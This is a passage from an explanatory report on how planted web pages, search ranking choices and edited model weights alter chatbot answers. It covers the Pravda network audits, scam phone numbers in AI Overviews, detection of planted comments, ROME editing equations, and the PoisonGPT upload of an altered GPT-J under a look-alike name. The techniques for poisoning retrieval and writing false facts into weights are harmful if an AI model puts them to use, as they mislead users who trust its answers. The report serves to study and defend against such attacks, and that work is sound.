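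The figure of 374 comes from the firm itself. IlSoftware.it points out in *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* that it is not an independent census and that the full extent of the campaign is unknown. The figure counts the brands that the fraudsters targeted, and chatbots may have given out false numbers for only some of them. Kurir reports tens of thousands of planted pages and an unknown number of victims.

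The researchers say they reported their findings to Google and OpenAI without success. Google classed misleading AI answers as "out of scope" for its Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible", on the grounds that a model's answers vary between queries. Most of the impersonated companies the researchers contacted said the problem wasn't theirs to solve because nobody had breached their systems.

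Google's answer only settles what its reward programme covers, and the company may still remove the pages as spam. OpenAI's reason is harder to accept. Answers do vary, so one screenshot can't show how often people see a false number, but a number that appears in one answer out of 20 can still reach many customers. Asking the same question many times and reporting the share of answers that contain the number would show how often it appears.

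Jacobs reports in *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers* that Alex Rivlin, a Las Vegas estate agent, got a false phone number from Google's AI Overviews when he tried to book a shuttle for a European cruise. Within 24 hours he found fraudulent charges on his credit card. Few of the larger studies can show, as this case does, both that the system repeated a false claim and that the claim misled a user. But we can't infer from one case how often this happens, and Rivlin might have found the same number in an ordinary search.

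Fake shops work in a similar way. TechSpot's *Scammers are getting their fake shopping sites into ChatGPT's results* reports that Ask Silver, a service that checks for scams, found ChatGPT linking to cloned versions of two British retailers' websites. One of the retailers, Russell & Bromley, had gone into administration in January 2026 and no longer had a website, which left a data void that the fraudsters could fill. The other, Dunelm, still has an official website, so a missing source makes the fraud easier but isn't essential to it. Ask Silver's Anna Jones suggested that someone might have poisoned the data behind the model. OpenAI said it had removed the sites from its search index, which suggests that ChatGPT found them through retrieval.

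The company Podqi tested how often chatbots recommend risky shopping sites by asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy about 151 brands. It counted impersonators, revived versions of defunct shops and sellers of knock-offs as risky. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that such sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

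Those rates count every answer that showed a risky site, so they are closer to citation than to repetition. Of those answers, 57% recommended the site, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away. Small brands had the most trouble, perhaps because their own websites are harder to find. Podqi's figures don't show whether anyone built the fake shops with chatbots in mind.

### The Pravda network

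Propagandists usually want to change what people believe about a public event, where other sources are likely to contradict them. The best-known case is the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of the network's influence on chatbots. According to the Axios article *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, NewsGuard traced the network's launch to April 2022 and found that it had spread at least 207 provably false claims and covered 49 countries in dozens of languages. The sites only copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that they published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024.

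NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including those of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity, on 15 of the network's false narratives and reported that they repeated the claims about 33% of the time. It concluded that the network was flooding search results and web crawlers to distort language models' output, a tactic known as LLM grooming. Axios quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

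The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab reported in March 2025 that Wikipedia articles in many languages also cited sites in the Pravda network. A chatbot that reads such an article may pick up the network's claim with Wikipedia as the source, and an audit that looks for Pravda addresses among the chatbot's sources would miss it. Propagandists could have added these links, but so could volunteers who mistook the sites for newspapers.

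### A second audit with a much lower rate

In April 2025, about a month after NewsGuard's report, four researchers based in Britain and Switzerland ran their own test. They published the results that October in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review as *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots through their ordinary web interfaces, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Each question asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of online sources. They then read every answer and recorded whether it supported the false claim and whether it cited a Pravda site.

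| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Ten | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 |
| Material | 15 false narratives | 13 questions, five of them adapted from NewsGuard's |
| Full list of questions published | No, according to Alyukov and colleagues | Yes |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | About 33% | 5% (21 of 416) |

Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers, or 8%. Only four of those, about 1% of all answers, used a Pravda link to support the false claim. Of the other 30, about two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to known disinformation, while the rest treated the Pravda page as one side of conflicting reports. Only one of the 30 explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

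How often a chatbot cited Pravda was a poor guide to how often it repeated Pravda's claims. Copilot accounted for almost all the citations, but Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers. Only four false answers cited Pravda for the false claim, so the other 17 must have cited another source for it or none.

### How the questions shape the result

Alyukov and colleagues used three kinds of question. Three questions were general, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, a subject mainstream journalists have covered at length. Five were highly specific and matched stories found only in pro-Kremlin sources, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia. Another five came from NewsGuard and were also narrow, such as whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network.

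| Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| General (3) | 96 | 0 |
| Adapted from NewsGuard (5) | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
| Specific (5) | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

An audit's overall rate is an average of these rates, weighted by how many questions of each kind the auditors chose to ask:

overall rate = Σⱼ wⱼrⱼ

Here wⱼ is the share of questions of kind *j*, and rⱼ is the rate for that kind. With the mix in this audit, the result is 8.2%. The same chatbots would have cited Pravda in about 1.3% of answers if nine questions in ten had been general and the rest specific, and in 12.5% if all had been specific. Nobody outside the companies knows the mix that real users ask, so we can't tell from either audit how often people come across the network's claims.

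But the choice of subjects can't explain the whole gap between 33% and 5%. Even if all 21 false answers had come from the five NewsGuard questions, their rate would have been 21 out of 160, or 13%. Wording and scoring probably account for some of the rest. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and that it counted answers in which the chatbot had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own plain yes-or-no questions may have made a correct denial easier. The two audits also tested different sets of chatbots, and developers may have responded to NewsGuard's report before the second test.

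The lower figure has weaknesses too. It comes from 416 answers to only 13 questions, and repeating a question 32 times reveals little about how chatbots answer others. The researchers call the study preliminary for this reason. The study also had no control question about a false claim that nobody had published, which would have shown how often chatbots say yes to a plausible invention. The researchers argue that the chatbots weren't just saying yes, because they didn't make up web addresses and several gave the same false answer to the same question. The matching answers aren't conclusive, because two models could both guess yes.

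### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues found that Pravda citations appeared only where a search would find little else. They reason that if grooming had worked, the citations should have appeared across all kinds of question, and they conclude that data voids are the better explanation. For a user to get a false answer, the question has to be very specific, the subject has to be poorly covered, and the chatbot's safeguards have to fail, which they consider unlikely in normal use.

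A defender of the grooming theory can reply that planted pages would also succeed first in data voids, as the benchmark experiments on retrieval suggest. Alyukov and colleagues themselves describe NewsGuard's idea of grooming as covering pages planted for search engines to index as well as for training. A deliberate campaign aimed at search could therefore produce the pattern they found, with no effect on the general questions and some effect on the narrow ones.

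The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They argue that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered it. That is fair evidence against careful targeting, but a network that publishes 3.6 million articles a year will cover some subjects that nobody else has, even without targeting them.

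Dougan's speech shows that one propagandist wanted to influence AI, and the American Sunlight Project judged that the network seemed built more for chatbots than for human readers. Neither shows that chatbots were influenced. Alyukov and colleagues warn that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, so outside reports of success may help the propagandists.

The two accounts in this dispute largely explain different things. The data void explains why a chatbot picks up a page, and grooming concerns why somebody published it, so both can be true of the same answer. They favour different remedies. If the voids matter most, it helps to have reliable outlets cover neglected subjects or to show a warning when a search finds little. If the network matters most, search operators should exclude its sites. Exclusion alone might have done little about the 17 false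 answers that had no Pravda link supporting them, although a chatbot can draw on a page it doesn't cite. Neither audit can show whether an uncited claim came from a search or from the model's weights. Pravda pages in Common Crawl, the public web archive, would influence answers through the weights.

### Later campaigns and audits

In July 2026, the British think tank Demos published findings on another Russian source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights organisation, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and both the EU and the US have sanctioned it. Nilsson-Julien reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that Demos turned 50 narratives from ten of the foundation's articles into prompts in English, French and German. One narrative claimed that Ukraine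 was putting the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products.

Demos tested models from xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, and all five cited the foundation favourably at least once. 52% of the answers rejected or debunked the claims in some way. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. Demos judged that the remaining 16.6% served the propaganda, either by endorsing a claim or by treating the foundation's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate.

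That last figure isn't directly comparable with the 5% in the earlier audit, though it is about three times as high. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the false claim. Also counting the ten or so answers that presented Pravda pages as one side of conflicting reports would have raised their rate to about 7.5%. The rest of the difference could come from the prompts, which Demos drew entirely from one outlet's own stories, or from the models. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that the version tested, GPT-4.1 Mini, had since been retired and had been available only to developers, never in ChatGPT. Mistral likewise distinguished the raw model from its finished product. In their replies, neither company disputed what the models wrote, but both distinctions limit what we can conclude from the study about ordinary users.

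Carl Miller, one of the researchers, worries that GEO firms are rapidly developing techniques that a hostile government could adopt, though he doesn't accuse the firms of working for states. Demos thinks the foundation already uses many small technical signals to make its pages look legitimate to AI systems.

At least one government has hired an advertising firm to plant material for chatbots to find. In August 2026, *The Guardian* reported on a fake American think tank, funded by Israel, that aimed to prime chatbots with pro-Israel arguments. The think tank's website published more than half a million words in nine days, including 73 unsigned reports within two days, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, found that the Israeli government had paid the firm that built the site nearly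 a million dollars through subcontracts.

Those figures measure effort, and no one has published how often chatbots cited the reports or repeated their arguments. The volume of text is a poor predictor of either because, unlike Germain's hot-dog page, a new think tank's reports on Israel compete with a vast amount of existing coverage.

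## What can search operators, platforms and index owners change?

A planted page competes with everything else on its subject, and other people influence which of that material reaches a language model. Search operators rank the pages, AI companies choose which sources their chatbots use, moderators delete comments, and firms decide who can add files to their internal collections. All of them can change what a model asserts without writing anything false.

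### Ranking, extracts and removal

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about when Tarrowby Bridge opened by reading the first five search results. The parish history is third and the county survey fourth, and both give 1934. A page that wrongly gives 1927 is seventh, and none of the other results mentions the date. If the search operator moves the two local sources down to ninth and tenth, the false page rises to fifth and becomes the only result the chatbot reads that gives a date. A person could scroll down to the local sources, but they are no longer among the results the chatbot reads. The operator may have had an innocent reason for the change, such as a general preference for sites that are updated often.

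The operator also chooses the extract shown with each result. If the parish history records that a temporary footbridge opened in 1927 and the present bridge replaced it in 1934, an extract that ends before the second date supports the wrong year for the present bridge. The agents in the main Cornell Tech test read only the extracts shown with results.

Google can demote sites that break its spam rules or remove them from its results. It looks for violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers. Google also generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its site. This gives new pages on trusted sites an advantage, which may be one reason fraudsters put false airline phone numbers on compromised government and university sites.

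### Whose index does a chatbot search?

Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode draw on Google's own index, so one ranking decision can affect many answers. AI Overviews has more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than one billion, according to Thurrott's *Google Allows UK News Publishers to Opt Out of its AI Search*.

ChatGPT's sources are harder to trace. In *ChatGPT built its own search index*, Tomek Rudzki of Peec AI, which sells monitoring of AI search, examines the data that ChatGPT's servers send to a user's browser. He reports that a field naming the source of each result was visible for two months in 2026 and held four values. He identifies one, Labrador, as OpenAI's own index and the other three as services that copy results from search engines, including Google. A colleague also asked ChatGPT about a website that had no search traffic, and Google's tool for site owners recorded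 a spike on the days he asked.

Rudzki adds that Microsoft names ChatGPT among the products that use Web IQ, Microsoft's service for supplying search results to AI systems. Much of his account rests on his own reading of internal labels, and OpenAI was still testing different arrangements in September. But his account fits older evidence. *ChatGPT Using SerpApi To Scrape Google Search Results* (Search Engine Roundtable, August 2025) relayed a report that OpenAI was getting some Google results on news and sport through the company SerpApi.

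Smaller AI companies have few web indexes to choose from. Brave (2026), which sells access to its own index, counts only three large ones in the West: its own, Google's and Bing's. It points out that Microsoft closed Bing's public developer interface in August 2025 and that Google later took legal action against SerpApi. Brave benefits from this argument, since it presents itself as the only remaining choice. Huang, in *The Startup Powering Perplexity, Meta's AI Search*, named Meta, Perplexity, Mistral and Cohere as Brave's customers, but that was when Perplexity's valuation was nearing $9 billion, and the arrangements may have changed.

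If ChatGPT is working from copied Google results, a demotion by Google can change what ChatGPT tells its users. But Rudzki found that ChatGPT keeps stored copies of some pages, so a false page could still be available to it after Google has removed that page.

### Google's rule on AI answers

On May 15, 2026, three months after Germain's hot-dog test, Google expanded the definition of spam in its search policies to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". The old definition covered techniques for deceiving users or manipulating Google's systems into ranking content highly. Schwartz compares the two versions in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*.

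Google's changelog says the update clarifies that the policies apply to all of Google Search, and the update adds no new rules, according to *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (PPC Land, 2026). *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google said it had already been enforcing the policies. If so, the hot-dog page got through while the rules were in force, and a change of wording alone wouldn't have stopped it.

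Some methods that GEO firms use clearly risk breaking Google's rules. In its guide for site owners, Google warns that creating a separate page for every variation of a question, mainly to manipulate rankings or AI answers, violates its rule against mass-produced content. Its position on planted mentions is less clear. The same guide says that seeking "inauthentic" mentions on other sites is less helpful than it might seem, which is advice rather than a prohibition.

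Google also has a rule against using another site's good reputation to rank higher, but it says press-release services and forums don't normally break it. The consultant's "bestselling" press release and a paid comment on Reddit could fall under those exceptions, although the broad new definition might still cover them. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* concludes that nobody outside Google knows how it distinguishes an earned mention from an engineered one. Google began a spam update in June that enforces the policy, but hasn't said whether it will treat manipulation of AI answers differently from other spam.

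### Detecting planted text

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech tested whether software could detect their planted comments. One common filter measures how surprising a text is to a language model, because text optimised by computer for an attack often reads like gibberish. They compared 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 ordinary ones of the same length. The planted ones were less surprising, because a language model had written the planted text as fluent advertising, while real people write messily. A filter that removed the most surprising text would therefore have removed honest comments and kept the planted ones.

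Another option is to ask a language model to judge each snippet. The researchers estimated that this would increase model calls by 7–11% if the agent checked only user-generated pages, and by 33–61% if it checked everything. A cautious filter would also reject honest comments that name a product.

A search operator can instead change the ranking. In Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, the targets are pages that someone has rewritten to suit an AI system's preferences, for instance by adding statistics and authoritative phrasing, without making them false. Fact-checking is no help against such pages. The researchers trained a small addition to an existing ranking model on pairs of documents, so that it would place the original page, and another relevant page, above the rewritten one. They measure the change for each document as

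r(q, d) = log [π_new(d | q) ÷ π_old(d | q)]

Here π is the share of the total ranking weight that a document *d* gets for question *q*. If a rewritten page's share falls from 0.30 to 0.10, r is log(1/3), or about −1.1. A second component gives the answering model written guidance on which sources to trust. Together, the two components cut the average success rate of seven rewriting methods from 50.3% to 6.2% across five models, while the models kept using 94.1% of the honest evidence.

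This is the most encouraging result for operators, though it comes from a prepared set of documents rather than a live search engine. A filter also gives its owner a lot of discretion. The ranking model learns which documents to prefer from training pairs, and the formula doesn't require the preferred document to be more accurate. An operator could use the same method to demote a competitor's pages or one side of a political dispute.

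### Choosing, blocking and licensing sources

An AI company can exclude a site or pay for access to its data. Rudzki describes Yelp and TripAdvisor as licensed partners of ChatGPT, so a restaurant's listing on either could affect ChatGPT's restaurant recommendations. He also found a shopping experiment labelled "chatgpt-shopping-noamazon". The label suggests OpenAI was testing results without Amazon, but doesn't show what changed for users.

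Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, measured the result of such choices by asking four chatbots 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages on 7,675 sites. The combined citations had a Gini index of 0.68, where 0 means every site gets the same number of citations and a value near 1 means a few sites get nearly all of them. The researchers also ran the pages they could download through a detector of AI-written text.

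| Chatbot | Sources cited per answer | Gini index | Sources classed as AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 14.7 | 0.648 | 7.3% |
| Gemini | 7.3 | 0.595 | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 7.9 | 0.563 | 9.4% |
| Copilot | 8.4 | 0.492 | 27.8% |

The 25 most-cited sites, about 0.3% of the total, received 23.8% of the citations. Wikipedia came first, with 15.2% of that group's citations, or about 3.6% of all citations. Government sites together received about 7.9% of all citations. Most of the other sites appeared only once.

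So a few sites matter a great deal, but no single site dominates the answers as a whole. Spreading citations across more sites isn't necessarily better. Of the four chatbots, Copilot had the least concentrated sources but also the highest share of AI-written ones. However, AI-written pages aren't always wrong, and four chatbots are too few to establish a pattern.

The choice of questions also affects how sites rank. Zhang and colleagues refer to an analysis by the GEO firm Profound of more than 4 billion citations, in which Reddit was the most cited site across ChatGPT, AI Overviews and Perplexity. People asking for product advice will probably see Reddit cited more often than people asking about climate policy.

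When a site is blocked, a chatbot may not find a better source to replace it. In the Cornell Tech blocking test, Co-STORM didn't search further to replace the missing sites. It retrieved an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5 and cited fewer sources.

Publishers can also withdraw their own pages. For about 18 months, those who wanted to stay out of Google's AI features had to give up visibility in ordinary search, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* (2026). On June 3, 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to give publishers a separate control, and Google launched one in the UK that day. The CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026) forbids Google from ranking publishers lower elsewhere in search because they use the control. Google has until December 3 to comply, and three more months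 to add a control for individual pages.

Opting out protects publishers, but it may make some answers easier to change. If the county survey's owner opted out, one fewer source would contradict a page giving 1927. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite earlier research in which reputable news sites were more likely to block AI crawlers than sites that carried misinformation were.

### Reddit, Wikipedia and their moderators

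Moderators and volunteer editors decide whether a planted comment stays up long enough for a search engine to copy it. After an early draft of the Cornell Tech study became public, several online communities told the researchers or the press that people were already planting text to influence chatbots. The moderators of a supplements forum on Reddit acknowledged such attempts and changed their practices. These reports are evidence of attempts, but nobody has published how many planted comments the moderators caught or how many reached a chatbot's answer.

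Moderation also varies between communities. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which well-organised Reddit communities policed themselves much more than others did, and some of the less organised ones consistently upvoted unreliable material. Wikipedia's record is also mixed. One editor on the Chinese-language site wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history, and nobody exposed them for more than a decade, until 2022.

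Moderators can also remove true statements. If an agent keeps returning to the same few forum threads about cancelling a subscription, the moderators can change its advice by deleting one helpful reply or a whole thread. Other members may notice and complain, a check that a search engine's ranking lacks. A deletion may take time to affect answers, because search indexes and stored copies lag behind the live page.

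### A company's own files

Many firms give staff a chatbot that searches internal documents, such as policies, meeting notes and customer records. PoisonedRAG assumes that an attacker can add text to the collection being searched. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is often unrealistic for a private collection, where an outsider can't just post a comment. But anyone who can save a file to an indexed folder can add text, and so can an intruder who steals that person's password.

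One document may be enough to change an internal chatbot's answer, because an organization often has few files on a given subject. Suppose the county council's chatbot searches the council's own files, and only the survey dates Tarrowby Bridge. If an employee adds a memo that gives the date as 1927, the chatbot has one file for each date. An employee who can also edit the survey could remove the true date. A simple retriever that ranks by similarity won't rank the survey higher just because an engineer wrote it. Fewer people will see the answer than on the web, since only those with access to the chatbot can, but they may act on it at work.

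The number of people who can add files matters a great deal. If 400 employees can do so, and each account has an invented 0.5% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that an intruder gets into at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

assuming the accounts are independent. With only ten such accounts, it falls to about 5%. If the chatbot also searches incoming emails or support tickets, customers and strangers can add text without any account. A firm can reduce the risk by limiting the chatbot to approved folders and recording who changed each file. That gives more power to whoever approves the folders, who can leave out an inconvenient report without editing a word of it.

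### The case for filtering and the case against

The strongest argument for letting operators filter is that a search engine without filters would favour whoever published the most pages. One example of filtering is Google's site reputation rule, which, according to ITIF's *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), let Google demote a casino advertisement that someone had placed on a respected medical site to exploit the site's ranking.

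Publishers object that sponsored sections and product reviews are an ordinary source of income. In The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, they complain that one manual penalty could remove such a section from search almost overnight. The European Commission opened an investigation in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for large platforms. Google announced in its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) that from August 30 these penalties would no longer affect results for users in the European Economic Area. The company warned that applying the DMA too broadly could stop it from dealing with real manipulation. A Commission spokesman welcomed the end of a policy that had "unfairly penalised publishers", according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News.

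Wen and colleagues argue more broadly that influence over AI answers is becoming concentrated, because small changes in what a system retrieves can change its answers for a great many people, who have little means of contesting them. Someone who gets ten search results can at least compare them. They propose making answers easier to challenge and letting outsiders audit what influenced them.

In Britain, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to rank unpaid results, including those in its AI features, by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. The CMA's *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) also requires Google to offer a way to settle disputes with publishers whom it has manually excluded from its index. These rules seem better than banning filters because they let the operator remove spam while giving the people affected a way to object,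 though they don't help a reader who never learns that a page was missing.

None of these disputes involves an operator deliberately steering a chatbot to a particular factual answer, and nobody appears to have documented such a case. The European investigation concerned publishers' commercial pages. Search Engine Journal reports that, in a count by the company SE Ranking, Google's own properties made up as much as a fifth of the citations in AI Mode. That could reflect favouritism, or a Google Maps listing could have been the most useful source for a question about a local shop. Google (2026) denies giving its own products special treatment in search.

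The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none has occurred, since outsiders can't see why a page lost its place and a chatbot's answers vary anyway. Since Google's European change, the same page can rank differently depending on where the user is, so researchers could look for a case by asking AI Overviews the same questions in Dublin and London and comparing the sources and answers.

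## What can someone who uploads an altered model achieve?

A search operator can change its rankings from one day to the next, but a model's weights stay the same until somebody alters or replaces the file. Anyone with a suitable computer can alter an open-weight model and upload the result, but getting other people to use it is harder.

### Where a model keeps a fact

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step gathers information from earlier words, and a feed-forward step then transforms the result. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) investigated which of these steps a model relies on to recall a fact.

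"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested how GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, completed 1,000 factual statements, such as one that places the Space Needle in Seattle. The researchers scrambled the model's internal representation of the subject, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored one internal state at a time and measured how much of that probability returned. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Around that position, the contribution of the feed-forward steps peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

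The researchers therefore treated a middle feed-forward layer as a store of facts. The first half of the layer turns the subject into a list of numbers called a key, *k*. The second half is a grid of weights, the matrix *W*, which turns the key into another list, called a value, *v*, that contains what the model has learned about the subject. In this view, looking up a fact is the multiplication Wk = v.

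### Writing 1927 into the weights

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one such matrix. Suppose an editor wants a model to say that Tarrowby Bridge opened in 1927 instead of 1934. ROME first computes a key for the bridge, k*, by running about 50 short random texts through the model, each followed by "Tarrowby Bridge", and averaging the resulting keys.

The editor also needs a value, v*, that makes the model answer 1927. ROME finds it by adjusting a trial value until the model gives 1927 a high probability. A penalty discourages changes to how the model would complete "Tarrowby Bridge is a", so that the model still describes it as a bridge.

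The new matrix W' has to satisfy W'k* = v* while disturbing other facts as little as possible. If K holds the existing keys and V their values, ROME minimises ‖W'K − V‖ under that condition. The solution is

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

with

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the bridge example |
|---|---|---|
| W, W' | The layer's matrix before and after the edit | W leads to 1934 if the model knows the date, and W' leads to 1927 |
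| k* | The subject's key | Stands for "Tarrowby Bridge" |
| v* | The value the editor wants | Leads the model to answer 1927 |
| Wk* | The value the layer returns now | Leads the model to answer 1934 |
| C | KKᵀ, a summary of which patterns are common among existing keys, estimated from Wikipedia text | Helps to protect what the model knows about other subjects |
| Λ | The gap between the wanted and current values, scaled to fit | The shift from 1934 to 1927 |

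The raised ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. Multiplying the new matrix by the bridge's key shows that the edit works:

W'k* = Wk* + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*

For any other key *k*, the layer's output changes by Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk. If C were the identity matrix, which leaves every key unchanged, and k* had length 1, a different bridge whose key had no overlap with k* would keep its old value. A bridge with an overlap of 0.6 would receive 60% of the shift, and the model might get that bridge's date wrong too. The real C⁻¹ reduces this spillover by giving less weight to patterns that many keys share.

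On a standard set of 10,000 facts, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer 99.8% of the time. Editing also takes little time. *Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a related method, MEMIT, took almost 170 seconds to edit ten facts in a model with seven billion weights.

### Planting common and obscure falsehoods

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, tested whether such methods could plant misinformation in five open-weight models with seven or eight billion weights: Llama 3, two versions of Mistral, Alpaca and Vicuna. Some of the falsehoods were about everyday subjects, such as "Vaccines contain microchips". Others, which they called long-tail, used specialist terms, such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination".

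The researchers compared ROME with ordinary fine-tuning (further training) of a single layer, and with only stating the falsehood in the prompt. The prompt method changes no weights, so it is closer to retrieval than to an altered upload. They asked a standard question, a reworded one, and one that used another name for the subject, such as "immunizations" for vaccines. The percentages below are averages across the five models.

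| Method and falsehood | Standard question | Reworded question | Another name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, everyday | 73.6% | 48.6% | 50.4% |
| ROME, long-tail | 65.2% | 47.6% | 15.6% |
| One-layer fine-tuning, everyday | 60.2% | 44.6% | 48.6% |
| One-layer fine-tuning, long-tail | 50.6% | 36.6% | 31.6% |
| Prompt only, everyday | 92.2% | 76.8% | 84.8% |
| Prompt only, long-tail | 88.6% | 82.8% | 53.4% |

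Chen and colleagues conclude that everyday falsehoods are easier to plant than long-tail ones. With ROME, most of that advantage appears when the question uses another name for the subject. The models gave some of the everyday false answers before any edit, so the increase is a better measure of what ROME did. On reworded questions, ROME raised the rate of false answers by 47.4 points for long-tail falsehoods and 41.6 for everyday ones.

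An obscure subject therefore helps an editor much less than it helps someone planting a web page, because the editor doesn't have to outrank other pages, whether they are a parish history and a county survey or the thousands that name Paris as the capital of France. But the model may barely connect an obscure subject's different names. If local people call Tarrowby Bridge "the Iron Bridge", the edit could easily fail to affect answers to questions that use that name.

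The edits had little effect on the models' other abilities. After one ROME edit that planted misinformation, Llama 3's average score fell from 62.4% to 61.1% on one general-knowledge test and from 35.8% to 35.2% on another. Its score on a test of reasoning about sentences stayed at 85.0%. Edits that corrected genuine errors produced similar scores, so these tests can't distinguish a malicious edit from a helpful one.

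General scores can still miss side effects. When the researchers used ROME to plant one sexist sentence in Llama 3, the model also gave more biased answers about race, religion and sexual orientation. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) likewise found that weight edits interfered more with unrelated knowledge than falsehoods placed in the prompt did, and that the edits' success varied more.

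### Harder tests of the same edits

Many published success rates come from tests that help the edited model pass. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, explain that the usual test supplies the correct words as the model writes, so an early mistake can't affect the rest of the answer. The test also cuts the answer off at the expected length. A model that answered "1927, or possibly 1934" could pass because the test would score only the first year.

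The researchers let the models write freely and used another model to judge the whole answer. In their first experiment, they used six editing methods to correct answers that a version of Llama 2 had got wrong. The methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier reports.

Two weak methods, GRACE (about 1% success) and WISE (about 22%), pull that average down. ROME corrected 56–69% of errors across three models when the question matched the one used for the edit, and 41–57% when the researchers reworded it. On a set of deliberately false statements, which is closer to planting 1927, ROME succeeded 84–88% of the time with the original wording and 42–49% with the reworded question. A single edit can therefore change the answer to a chosen question quite reliably, but users who phrase the question differently may often get another answer.

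Edits made one after another damage each other, and after 1,000 of them the average success rate fell to about 10%. That matters to someone who wants to rewrite much of a country's history, but changing the year a bridge opened takes only one edit. Some methods, such as MEMIT, can insert many facts at once. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) reports that MEMIT put 10,000 facts into GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, with a 96.6% success rate on the standard questions.

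### PoisonGPT

In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin of the company Mithril Security uploaded an altered model to the public hub Hugging Face (*PoisonGPT*). They downloaded GPT-J from the page of EleutherAI, an open-source research group, and used ROME to make it name Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. They then uploaded it under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

They compared the altered and original models on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, and found that accuracy differed by only 0.1%. A general safety test may therefore reveal little about an altered fact. The result also doesn't show that the model's other facts were intact, because ToxiGen hardly tests them. The company was developing a product to prove where a model had come from, so it had a commercial reason to stress the danger.

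According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the model's Hugging Face page said that the uploader wasn't the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research. The page didn't mention the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril Security publicly admitted that the model was malicious.

The demonstration shows that the upload was possible. Huynh and Hardouin describe a hypothetical school that deploys the model as a history tutor. They do not report that any outside organisation used the file or that it misled any students.

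### From an upload to an answer

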